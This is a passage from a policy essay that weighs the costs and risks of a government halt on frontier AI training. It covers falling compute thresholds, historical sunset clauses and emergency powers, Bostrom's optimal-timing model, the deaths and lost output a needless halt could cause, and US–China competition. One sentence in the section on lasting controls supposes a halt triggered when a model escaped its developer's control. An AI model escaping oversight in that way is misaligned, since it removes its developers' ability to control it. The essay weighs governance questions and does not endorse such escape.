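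These assumptions probably exaggerate the problem, because a ban on making AI chips would shrink the overhang, and research would slow if nobody could test new methods at full scale. Even under these assumptions, a one-year halt would take only about a year and a half to unwind. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* suggests a different design, in which all the leading companies follow one schedule of training, evaluation and approval. If a halt began with such a schedule for ending it, officials would not have to devise one while everyone feared the jump.

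One reply to Matthew Barnett's essay argues that researchers could keep working during a halt and governments could allow particular kinds of AI as experts found them safe. It adds that refusing to build a stop button because the extra time might not be needed would be foolhardy. This is a good defence of having the capacity to halt, but it does not show that anyone would lift a halt once it was in place.

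### A limit that has to keep falling

During a long halt, regulators would have to lower the training threshold over time to keep the rules as strict as they were at the start, because algorithms become more efficient.

If efficiency multiplies by *g* each year, a threshold that starts at 10²⁶ operations must fall to 10²⁶ ÷ *g*ᵗ after *t* years. A hundredfold fall, to 10²⁴, takes log 100 ÷ log *g* years, which is about 4.2 years if efficiency triples every year and about 2.6 if it grows sixfold.

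The next table shows how many chips a developer would need to reach each threshold in three months. It assumes Nvidia H100s that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second, about 40 per cent of their maximum. The costs are rough, and are based on Sastry and colleagues' estimate for 10²⁶ operations and Matthew Barnett's for 10²⁴.

| Training threshold (operations) | Years until needed, if efficiency triples yearly | Years until needed, if it grows sixfold yearly | Chips for a three-month run | Rough cost |
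|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 0 | 0 | 32,000 | $100 million |
| 10²⁵ | 2.1 | 1.3 | 3,200 | $10 million |
| 10²⁴ | 4.2 | 2.6 | 320 | $1 million |
| 10²³ | 6.3 | 3.9 | 32 | $100,000 |

At the top of the table, inspectors need to watch only companies that can fill a large data centre. At 10²⁴ operations, they also have to watch universities, start-ups and anyone with a million dollars to spend on rented chips. The American export rule of November 2026 has a limit equal to about 760 H100s, so it would miss a 320-chip installation. At 10²³, the whole run needs only four ordinary eight-chip servers, which could fit in an office cupboard.

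*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommends thresholds partly because they spare small companies, academic institutions and individual researchers. A falling threshold gradually removes that protection. The paper proposes using a threshold only as a first filter, to decide which models deserve closer attention.

Falling hardware prices would also make a halt harder to maintain. Matthew Barnett notes that the price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. At that rate, if an international ban made chips eleven times as expensive, prices would return to their original level in about seven to ten years. He also thinks much of the progress in algorithms comes from small experiments and published ideas, so stopping it would mean policing speech. He concludes that a halt lasting more than a few decades would probably require a worldwide police state,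 though he says he is uncertain.

Efficiency may not keep improving at these rates. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes the gains as gradual, and a halt would slow them by keeping researchers from trying ideas on large models. Matthew Barnett cites an estimate that, in computer vision, the computation needed for a given performance halved about every nine months. At that pace, the threshold would take five years to fall a hundredfold, not much longer than in the table's slower case.

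Officials have to lower the threshold only if they are trying to keep AI capability from rising. A reporting rule that follows the most powerful models could raise its threshold as they advance and keep covering only a handful of companies. Even a fixed threshold covers more models as spending on AI grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 45 to 148 models above 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above 10²⁵. The falling threshold is therefore mainly a burden of using the capacity to halt over a long period. Merely keeping that capacity would impose the same burden only if governments lowered the threshold in advance, as the Compute Pause Button would.

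### Controls that lasted

American law on national emergencies shows how a temporary power can last for decades. In 1976 Congress passed the National Emergencies Act to end four old emergencies, one dating from 1933, and to prevent new ones from lingering. Under the act, an emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, after militants took hostages at the American embassy. The hostages came home in January 1981, but later presidents kept renewing the emergency for more than forty years.

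The expiry date is a weak limit because the president both uses the powers and decides whether to renew them. Congress originally gave itself a way to end an emergency without the president's agreement, but a Supreme Court decision in 1983 made that unworkable. Congress now needs either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. It voted twice in 2019 to end President Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions. It did end the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution and had already planned to end the emergency a month later.

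The purpose of the Iran emergency changed, though the case doesn't prove that the power was no longer needed, since the two countries remained hostile and the emergency supported sanctions that many in Congress wanted. An AI emergency might similarly begin because a model had escaped its developer's control and continue because it was a convenient way to manage chip exports.

Matthew Barnett uses nuclear power as an example of regulation that works like a ban. Building a reactor in the United States is legal, but he notes that capacity has been roughly flat since 1990, and he partly blames regulators who could keep adding requirements. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which began work in 1975, was blamed for accidents but got no credit for the electricity that plants produced. It requires operators to keep radiation exposure as low as reasonably achievable, which critics say encourages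 regulators to add another requirement whenever a plant becomes cheaper to run.

Other historians of the industry put more weight on economics. Growth in electricity demand slowed in the 1970s, interest rates rose, and utilities were already cancelling reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Engineers at MIT later found that safety rules accounted for only part of the rise in construction costs, and that builders had also become less productive. The history supports a limited version of the ratchet, in which a regulator with little reason to count a technology's benefits makes it more expensive for decades. Congress tried to correct this in 2024 by telling the commission to take more account of nuclear power's benefits.

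Matthew Barnett also cites Germany, which announced a three-month nuclear moratorium after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and closed its last reactors in 2023. But Germany had passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, and Angela Merkel's government had loosened it only months before the accident. The moratorium returned the country to a policy that many voters already favoured. Japan, where the accident happened, shut down all its reactors but has been restarting them since 2015. A halt on AI seems more likely to become permanent where much of the public wanted one before the emergency.

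### Controls that ended

In the early 1990s the American government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and generally allowed easy export only if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher used idle computers to try enough of them to read a protected message in eight days. American software companies complained that they were losing customers to foreign rivals, and campaigners challenged the rules in court. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export most commercial encryption products with keys of any length after a technical review.

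Some of the weak encryption remained in software. Programmers had built export-grade encryption into web servers and browsers so that American and foreign versions could communicate, and many never removed it. In 2015 researchers revealed the FREAK attack, which tricked a browser and a website into using the old weak keys. An attacker could break one of these keys with about $100 of rented computing, and roughly a quarter of secure web servers still accepted them. Similarly, repealing a law that required off-switches would not remove them from chips already in use. Data centres replace their chips within several years, so the switches would disappear sooner than the weak encryption did if manufacturers left them out of later chips.

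Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the American counterterrorism law of October 2001, took even longer to end. It let the FBI obtain business records for terrorism investigations, and the National Security Agency (NSA) used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The law was due to expire at the end of 2005, as Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* notes, but Congress kept extending it. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, exposed the collection in 2013, and Congress banned it in that form in 2015.

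The rest of Section 215 lapsed in March 2020, more than 18 years after it became law, because the House and Senate could not agree on a new version. The NSA had already stopped using the narrower phone-records programme that replaced bulk collection. Investigators could still use the old power in cases that had begun before the lapse.

A control can disappear much faster if one person can remove it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ for models trained on DNA or RNA, as *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* describes. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The reporting system had no large agency or group of businesses to defend it, and Congress had never made it law.

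Voluntary limits may be weaker still. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

None of these four controls ended because an official review found that the danger had passed. Companies objected to the encryption rules, legislators disagreed about Section 215, a new president disliked his predecessor's order, and competition made Anthropic's pledge harder to keep. A halt on AI would face the same pressures, and it would cost some of the world's richest companies a great deal. This is somewhat reassuring if alignment proves easy, but commercial pressure can also remove controls if alignment proves hard, when people would need them. The controls most likely to survive are the ones that cost companies little, such as a chip register.

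### Sunset clauses and treaty limits

A sunset clause makes a power expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. How often the power ends depends on the kind of law. *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) reports that most of the temporary laws he studied in Israel's parliament expired, contrary to the usual view. Texas has reviewed state agencies under its sunset law since 1977, and most have survived. The Texas Sunset Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews, after which the state closed 42 agencies and programmes outright, or 7 per cent. It abolished another 54 but transferred or merged their work.

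The difference may be that many temporary laws deal with a passing problem, while a state agency has staff and continuing work. Ballotpedia's *Sunset provision* reports that 35 American states adopted general sunset laws but closed few agencies under them, and some later repealed the laws. Waller's *The Expenditure Effects of Sunset Laws in State Governments* found that states with sunset programmes did spend less, apparently because legislators supervised officials more closely. A permanent AI inspectorate would resemble a Texas agency more than a temporary Israeli law, so an optimist should expect reviews to trim it but seldom close it.

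The record on withdrawing security powers is discouraging. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* describes a 2003 debate on renewing Britain's power to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely, in which only four members of the House of Lords spoke. *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (Berman, 2013) argues that sunset clauses make matters worse, because legislators accept a harsh measure as temporary and then fail to reconsider it when it is due to expire. *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* (Lauenroth, 2025) takes the opposite view. The open-ended authorisations for war that Congress passed in 2001 and 2002 support that view, since they would almost certainly have become narrower over time if they had included expiry dates.

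Experiments give Berman's argument some support. Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020), in *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, asked Israelis about letting interrogators use physical force on terrorism suspects. When the measure was presented as new, 59.2 per cent approved it. When it was presented as already in force, 74.8 per cent voted to extend it, though nobody had told them whether it worked. In another experiment, people could reject the measure, approve it permanently or approve it for a limited time, and 43.8 per cent chose a limited time while 17.5 per cent chose permanent approval.

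Motsenok and colleagues suggest requiring a larger majority for extensions. If legislators thought like these respondents, a two-thirds rule would block the new measure but still allow its renewal, so preventing renewal would take a required majority above three-quarters. But the respondents were members of the public answering one question about terrorism, and legislators voting on AI would face lobbying from companies that wanted the limits lifted.

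A renewal vote can fail without ending the activity, as happened with Section 702, an American power to collect foreigners' communications. The House rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218 in June 2026, according to WSOC-TV's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*. Democrats objected to President Trump's choice of an acting intelligence chief. The power lapsed on 12 June, but an existing court certification allowed collection to continue until March 2027 (Shutt, *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*). Companies that refused to comply still risked fines of $250,000 a day, according to WBAA's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026).

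*The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* (Jones and Quandt, 2025) concludes that sunset laws work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is an active choice. For AI, this would favour having any order to halt expire after a short period, perhaps 90 days, unless the legislature considered new evidence and renewed it. The chip register could run for longer between renewals, because letting it lapse every few months would destroy the readiness it was meant to provide. The law could also require officials to delete inspection records when a halt ended, so that the data could not be misused later.

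A treaty could set an end date for an international halt, but its members could also extend it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years. Its members made it permanent in 1995, when it had the support of nearly every government. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, depended on two rivals that no longer trusted each other, and it expired in February 2026 without a successor.

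A treaty could also set a minimum for the training threshold that could be lowered only by a new agreement. This would protect universities and small companies from steadily tighter monitoring, and would also act as a kind of sunset clause. With a minimum of 10²⁴ operations, a halt that began at 10²⁶ could hold capability still for only a few years. Governments would then have to either openly agree to monitor many more people or accept that capability would rise. An optimist about alignment might welcome that deadline, but someone who expects alignment to take decades would worry that the protection would end too soon.

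## What would be lost in a needless halt?

A needless halt would delay the treatments, inventions and income that more capable AI would have brought. Almost all of this loss would come from halting rather than from having the capacity to halt, because developers can keep training new models until a halt begins. Before then, the capacity delays benefits only if compliance takes up engineers' time, checks slow the chips down, or investors put in less money because they fear a shutdown.

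Those standing delays look short. Suppose again that effective computing power grows fourfold each year. A developer that loses 1 per cent of its chips' capacity to checks is then less than three days behind where it would have been. One that loses 10 per cent of its computing power because investors hold back is about four weeks behind. These delays do not lengthen each year unless the burden grows.

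Having the capacity could also make a halt more likely, and the resulting delay would add up over time. If it raised the yearly chance of a needless one-year halt by one percentage point, it would delay AI development by an average of 3.65 days for every year it was in place, or about five weeks over a decade. Optimists about alignment who expect officials to misread the evidence should therefore worry more about false alarms than about paperwork.

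### Bostrom's case against waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works out what people alive today would lose if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, were delayed. He has warned for many years that AI could cause human extinction, but here he compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery rather than Russian roulette, because the patient will die without the operation.

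He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If an aligned superintelligence produced treatments that kept everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07 per cent a year, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch also has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, the expected remaining lifespan is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97 per cent.

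The general condition for launching is:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) ÷ (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after. In the example, *m*₀ is 1/40 and *m*₁ is 1/1,400. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

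Bostrom does not recommend accepting a 97 per cent risk of extinction, and he says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Few people want to forgo superintelligence for ever, so he goes on to ask how long it is worth waiting. In this model, safety work reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people continue to die at the old rate. The best waiting time is:

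*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

In this formula *p*₀ is the initial risk, and *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk falls (about 0.105 if it falls by 10 per cent a year). If the formula gives a negative number, it is best to launch at once. Some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are:

| Yearly fall in risk | 1% initial risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
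|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | No wait | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | No wait | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting does little good when the initial risk is low. If the risk is 1 per cent, even halving it within a year removes only half a percentage point, and 2.5 per cent of people die in the meantime. Very slow safety work also favours launching early, because waiting then reduces the risk by almost nothing. The longest waits make sense when the risk is high and safety work progresses steadily but not quickly.

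Bostrom also tries discounting future years, making life after the launch better, and giving each extra year of life less value than the one before. These changes can greatly alter the best policy when the risk is high. With a 50 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, for example, a 3 per cent discount rate changes it from launching at once to waiting 29 years. With a 1 per cent risk they make little difference, and the best wait never exceeds about two months, so almost any halt would be too long if alignment were easy and everybody knew it.

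Bostrom's model, however, overestimates how many people would die during a short wait. It gives everyone a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, which would mean about 205 million deaths a year in a population of 8.2 billion. The real figure is about 62 million, or 0.76 per cent, because most people alive are young enough to expect several more decades. If safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, waiting becomes worthwhile in Bostrom's model once the initial risk is above 19 per cent. With the real death rate, that threshold falls to about 6 per cent. A risk of 1 per cent would still favour launching at once, but many people who call themselves optimists put the risk higher.

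### Moving quickly, then pausing

Bostrom does think a pause near the end of development can be worthwhile. He expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because researchers can then study the system and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, they reduce the risk by 70 per cent a year for the first three and a half months, 25 per cent a year for the following year, and 5 per cent a year or less after that. The risk almost halves within 1.3 years, and further waiting achieves much less. The best pause is therefore 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20 or 50 per cent, about three and a half months if it starts at 5 per cent, and none at all if it starts at 1 per cent.

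Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Unlike the halts that most plans describe, it would have developers finish training the system and then delay its release. A halt on training would stop them before they had the system that he most wants researchers to study. If he is right about when safety work goes fastest, a year's halt today achieves less than a year's pause just before release, even if alignment is hard.

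But a late pause also needs preparation. Bostrom extends his model to a case in which nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. Its initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent, and researchers test it each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 20 per cent risk fails a test 20 per cent of the time, so a single result is weak evidence, but repeated failures suggest serious danger. The best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to hold it back if it keeps failing.

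In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another scenario, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. People are better off on balance in both. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on them, which is as much a reason to make sure that a pause can end as it is to have the ability to pause.

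In the same model, checking needlessly delays a system whose true initial risk is only 1 per cent by up to 1.6 years on average, depending on the scenario. Launching it immediately would be best if anyone knew how safe it was. An optimist would start from a much lower estimate than the 50 per cent average of Bostrom's seven values, so they would need fewer passes to be convinced and would wait less.

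In a section called "Theory of second best", Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond the delay itself. Some are familiar, such as totalitarian enforcement, an overhang, and a temporary pause that becomes permanent. Others would add to the harm of a needless halt in particular. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. A halt with an exemption for national security could move AI work from civilian companies to the military, where fewer outsiders can see it and the alignment work may be less competent. A recession could make people see the world as a fight over limited resources. The world would also be exposed for longer to dangers that more advanced AI might have reduced, including those from existing AI.

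The list includes no estimates of how likely these harms are, and several of them come from bad preparation. Badly written rules can produce box-ticking instead of safety, and countries may cheat on an agreement that nobody can verify. Officials who had designed and tested a halt in advance would be less likely to make those mistakes than officials who improvised one after a disaster.

Bostrom is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading developer uses part of its lead to take precautions, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium is more likely to last too long, and a worldwide one is even more likely to. Even so, he thinks the United States and China might sensibly agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period if their projects were about equally advanced, perhaps with inspectors to confirm that the biggest data centres were idle.

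### How many deaths would a year's delay cause?

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Most of those who died during a one-year halt would have died anyway, because even an excellent new model could not have produced a tested drug in time to save them. The deaths that the halt caused would mostly come later. If the halt delayed a cure from reaching patients in 2036 until 2037, its toll would be the people who died in between whom the cure would have saved.

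A halt that delays all of AI's future medical benefits by a year would therefore lead to about as many additional deaths as AI would eventually prevent in a year. The table below shows this toll under several assumptions about what AI could do. The third column subtracts the contribution of existing models, which people could keep using. The last column also assumes that developers make up half of the lost time after the halt, since chips and methods may improve during it.

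| Share of deaths that AI would eventually prevent | Toll of a full year's delay | If existing models could prevent half of these deaths | If developers also made up half the lost time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 62,000 | 31,000 | 16,000 |
| 1% | 620,000 | 310,000 | 155,000 |
| 10% | 6.2 million | 3.1 million | 1.6 million |
| 97% | 60 million | 30 million | 15 million |

The bottom row corresponds to Bostrom's 1,400-year lives, since lowering the yearly risk of death from 1/40 to 1/1,400 is a 97 per cent reduction. The 620,000 deaths in the second row are roughly as many as malaria causes in a year. Even on modest assumptions, a needless halt could be a very serious mistake.

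The bottom row applies only if AI can nearly abolish ageing and a halt delays that. The upper rows are more plausible for less advanced systems. Bostrom himself doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly. Most deaths today are from age-related and other conditions that are hard to treat, and new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then take more years to reach patients around the world.

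He also thinks that if death rates changed suddenly around the arrival of superintelligence, they would be more likely to rise than to fall. People might use AI to make new biological weapons, or competition over AI might lead to a major war. Easy alignment would not prevent either. A halt that began before such systems existed would postpone those deaths as well as the cures. A halt that began afterwards could lead to more deaths if the next generation of AI would have provided defences.

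Officials who are unsure whether alignment is easy can compare these death tolls with what a halt might prevent. The sixty million deaths on the bottom row are about 0.7 per cent of the world's population, so even then a one-year halt would prevent more expected deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. On the 1 per cent row, a reduction of less than 0.01 percentage points would be enough. If alignment is easy, a halt achieves no such reduction, and nothing offsets the deaths it causes.

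### What existing AI would still deliver

Some of the best evidence of AI's value to medicine comes from systems that a halt on frontier training would not affect. In a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening that reported results in 2025 and included more than 100,000 women, radiologists who worked with AI found 29 per cent more cancers than those who followed the usual procedure, and had 44 per cent fewer scans to read. The number of lives saved may not rise by as much, because some tumours would never have become dangerous. Hospitals elsewhere could still adopt similar software during a halt.

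Drug discovery is similar. In 2025 the company Insilico Medicine published results from a trial of rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. Its researchers had used AI to choose the drug's biological target and design the molecule. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. The trial had only 71 patients, so the company still needed larger trials to establish that the drug works. More powerful AI might have found the molecule sooner, but the company would still have had to watch patients for months.

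These systems are specialised and needed far less computing power than a frontier model. A short halt would hardly affect their successors, but a long one might if officials kept lowering the training threshold. That would be more likely if they set a stricter threshold for biological models, as President Biden's 2023 order did. Governments that wanted to protect medical research would need to exempt such models or license them separately, although some of these models could help someone design a pathogen.

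General-purpose models would remain available too, and users are still learning what these models can do. A hospital that has not yet used an existing model to find patients for its trials loses nothing when developers stop training a better one. But this argument becomes weaker as the halt goes on, because after ten years people will probably have found most of the good uses for existing models.

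### Lost output

The same reasoning gives a rough figure for lost income. If AI gradually raises yearly output to a new level, delaying the whole process by a year costs a total of one year of the eventual gain. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in 2025 that AI would raise American output by 1.5 per cent by 2035. World output is about $110 trillion a year, so if the same percentages applied everywhere, a year's delay would cost about $700 billion on Acemoglu's figure and $1.7 trillion on Penn Wharton's. If AI eventually doubled world output, a year's delay would cost $110 trillion.

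Economists based the lower estimates on AI much like the systems that existed at the time. A halt on training would therefore forfeit only part of those gains, mostly by denying businesses the more reliable models that would make adoption worthwhile. The $110 trillion depends almost entirely on systems that nobody has built. A halt would therefore put the largest but least certain benefits at risk. Both lower estimates predate the models of 2026, and economists might now give higher ones.

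Economists have tried to weigh income against lives, though the two are hard to compare. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), one of the earlier models that Bostrom reviews, the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should use an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent yearly chance of extinction. Because the percentage gain in consumption is ten times the percentage risk of extinction, the society should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Jones starts from a ratio of about six, which rises as people become richer and value extra consumption less.

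When the society should stop developing AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, it should stop after 40 years, when consumption is 55 times higher and there is a 33 per cent chance that humanity has died out. If consumption loses its value faster (a relative risk aversion of 2), it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 per cent and the accumulated risk of extinction is about 4 per cent.

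If alignment is easy, the yearly chance of extinction from misaligned AI is close to zero, so Jones's reason for stopping disappears and a halt only costs people income. But if extra consumption quickly loses value as people get richer, that income is worth much less than its size suggests, at least to people who are already comfortable. Bostrom notes that the risk worth taking in Jones's analysis rises greatly once AI also reduces mortality. The case that a needless halt would be a disaster therefore depends more on medicine than on economic growth.

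In a 2020 paper that Bostrom also cites, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that faster growth can improve humanity's chance of long-run survival, even if it temporarily increases the danger, because rich societies can afford to spend more on protection. If he is right, a halt could prolong the period when societies can build dangerous technologies but will not spend enough to control them.

### What the company pauses reveal

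OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their own work in 2026. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's biggest training run was interrupted for a few weeks. If the run used 100,000 chips that would each rent for $2.50 an hour, leaving them all idle for three weeks would waste $126 million. The true cost could be much lower if OpenAI used the chips for something else, or higher if a competitor won customers in the meantime.

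But these losses fall on a company, and the public may lose much less. During the pause, a customer who wanted a better model could buy one from another developer, whose sales would rise as OpenAI's fell. If an enforced halt applied to every developer, no company would fall behind another that obeyed it, but patients and businesses could not get a more capable model from another developer.

Multiplying the losses from a three-week pause by 17 would be a poor way to estimate the losses from a year-long halt. A company can keep its staff and investors through a few weeks' pause, fill the time with safety work or postponed maintenance, and catch up afterwards. During a long halt, researchers would leave for other fields and investors would cancel data centres. A chip that lasts five years would also lose about a fifth of its useful life in a year, though if the halt covered only training, its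 owner could still earn money by running existing models.

The companies also chose what to suspend and when to resume, so they could protect their most valuable work and end a pause when the losses became uncomfortable. A government might order a halt at a much worse moment. The companies' pauses are reasonable evidence that a short halt is tolerable, but they provide almost no evidence about the medical or economic benefits that a year without new frontier models would delay.

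### People alive now and people to come

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström criticizes Bostrom for counting only people alive now and for assuming they care mainly about the length and quality of their own lives. He thinks most people would be appalled by an offer of 1,000 years of life in exchange for even a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone in 2030. People also care about their descendants and humanity's survival. Häggström wants developers to get informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent.

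These are strong objections to risking everyone's life for the sake of longevity. They are much weaker as reasons to think a halt would do little harm if alignment proves easy, because going ahead would then have been safe. Häggström himself calls the prospects for radical life extension "excellent" if developers build an aligned superintelligence. Anyone who accepts that must also accept that more people would die if that superintelligence were needlessly delayed.

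Bostrom points out that people who are old or ill have the most to lose from waiting, because they may not live to see the benefits, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait several years and still benefit. He thinks that giving more weight to the worst-off strengthens the case for moving quickly. That argument assumes the worst-off would receive the new treatments. If rich countries got them decades before poor countries, a year's halt would at first make very little difference to poor countries.

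Some people doubt that very long lives are worth much, because they think anyone who reaches about 70 has already had a full life. Bostrom replies that extra years seem unattractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. In a study he cites of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study shows that old people value their lives, but it doesn't measure what a thousandth year would be worth.

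His conclusions depend heavily on the size of the life extension. If a successful launch added 20 years of life rather than 1,360, and safety work reduced the risk by 10 per cent a year, waiting would be worthwhile at an initial risk of about 6 per cent instead of 19. People would also lose far fewer years of life in a needless halt. An optimist who expects AI to bring better cancer drugs rather than an end to ageing should use the upper rows of the table of deaths.

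Philosophers disagree about how much people who do not yet exist should count. In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, Elliott Thornley explains why we have conflicting intuitions about this. Future lives could contain the same joy, knowledge and love that make present lives valuable, so preventing them seems like a great loss. But if nobody creates a person who would have lived happily, no existing person is worse off, so it seems that nobody has been wronged.

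If we count future people, the loss from a short delay looks very small. Suppose a good future would last a million years and a one-year halt only postpones its start. The halt then loses about a millionth of that future, so it is worth ordering if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than one in a million. Bostrom argued along these lines in 2003, showing that even very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely.

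By the same arithmetic, a halt that never ends is much worse. If the good future depends on advanced AI, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the halt becomes permanent is equivalent to losing a thousand years, compared with one year for the delay itself. People who give great weight to future generations can accept a needless halt with little worry, provided they are very confident that someone will end it.

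## Would halting capacity weaken a state against its rivals?

A needless halt would do more harm if a rival kept developing AI in the meantime. Whether a rival could depends on whom the halt binds. A state might stop only its own developers, several states might stop together and check on one another, or one state might hold others back by controlling their supply of chips.

A state that stops only its own developers risks losing its lead, because foreign companies can catch up. When several states stop together, the main fear is that one of them will cheat. Even if nobody cheats, a common limit lets the others catch up with the leader. A state that holds others back by restricting their chips doesn't slow its own development, but it loses sales and gives the others a reason to build a chip industry that it cannot control.

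The capacity to halt does little of this damage until someone uses it. Routine checks would delay developers by a few days, which hardly matters to a country with a lead of several months. A false alarm is more serious, because a needless three-month halt could shorten that lead by three months.

The capacity to halt does create some ongoing disadvantages against rivals. Foreign buyers may distrust chips that Washington can control, and a rival could try to provoke a needless halt by staging an incident or spreading alarm. On the other hand, a government that can stop its own developers can offer a halt in negotiations. Without that power, its promise to halt would depend on the goodwill of its companies.

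The Trump administration has already used a power to restrict AI models at short notice. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from every customer, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). The order, which relied on national security and export controls, interrupted the use of two models but left Anthropic free to train others.

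### The case that a halt would help China

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump called the United States the world leader in "superintelligence", his name for AI. He said his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not let anything control or stifle the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He added that AI had some bad elements and needed careful management. His administration had titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and its officials often described winning as having most of the world run American models on American chips.

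David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser and now co-chairs his council of science advisers, argues that Anthropic wants government rules that would protect its own position and suppress cheaper open-source competitors, Fudan University reports. If he is right, a halt could help the largest American companies at home while Chinese developers, who publish many of the best open models, win customers abroad.

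Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, told the Financial Times a year earlier that China was going to win the AI race. He blamed Western cynicism, growing regulation by American states and China's cheaper energy. He soon softened this, saying that China was "nanoseconds" behind and that America had to win over the world's software developers. Huang also opposed strict export controls, arguing that they pushed Chinese customers towards Chinese chips. Nvidia stood to gain from looser controls, but his argument does not depend on his motives.

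These objections apply to different kinds of halt. Huang objects mainly to controlling others through their chips, and Trump objects to international rules. Almost everyone accepts that a long halt by one country would fail, including people who want a worldwide one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. If China joined but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expect the next country to catch up within a couple of years.

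### How long a lead would last

Other estimates of the American lead in models are close to six months. Epoch AI, a research institute, found in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. One estimate from September 2026 put the best freely downloadable models, many of which are Chinese, six to eight months behind the best closed ones. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

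The lead in hardware looks much larger. Epoch estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in a large sample of AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. In November 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese chip makers were probably "many years behind", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. China does better in models than in chips partly because its developers can use published research and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

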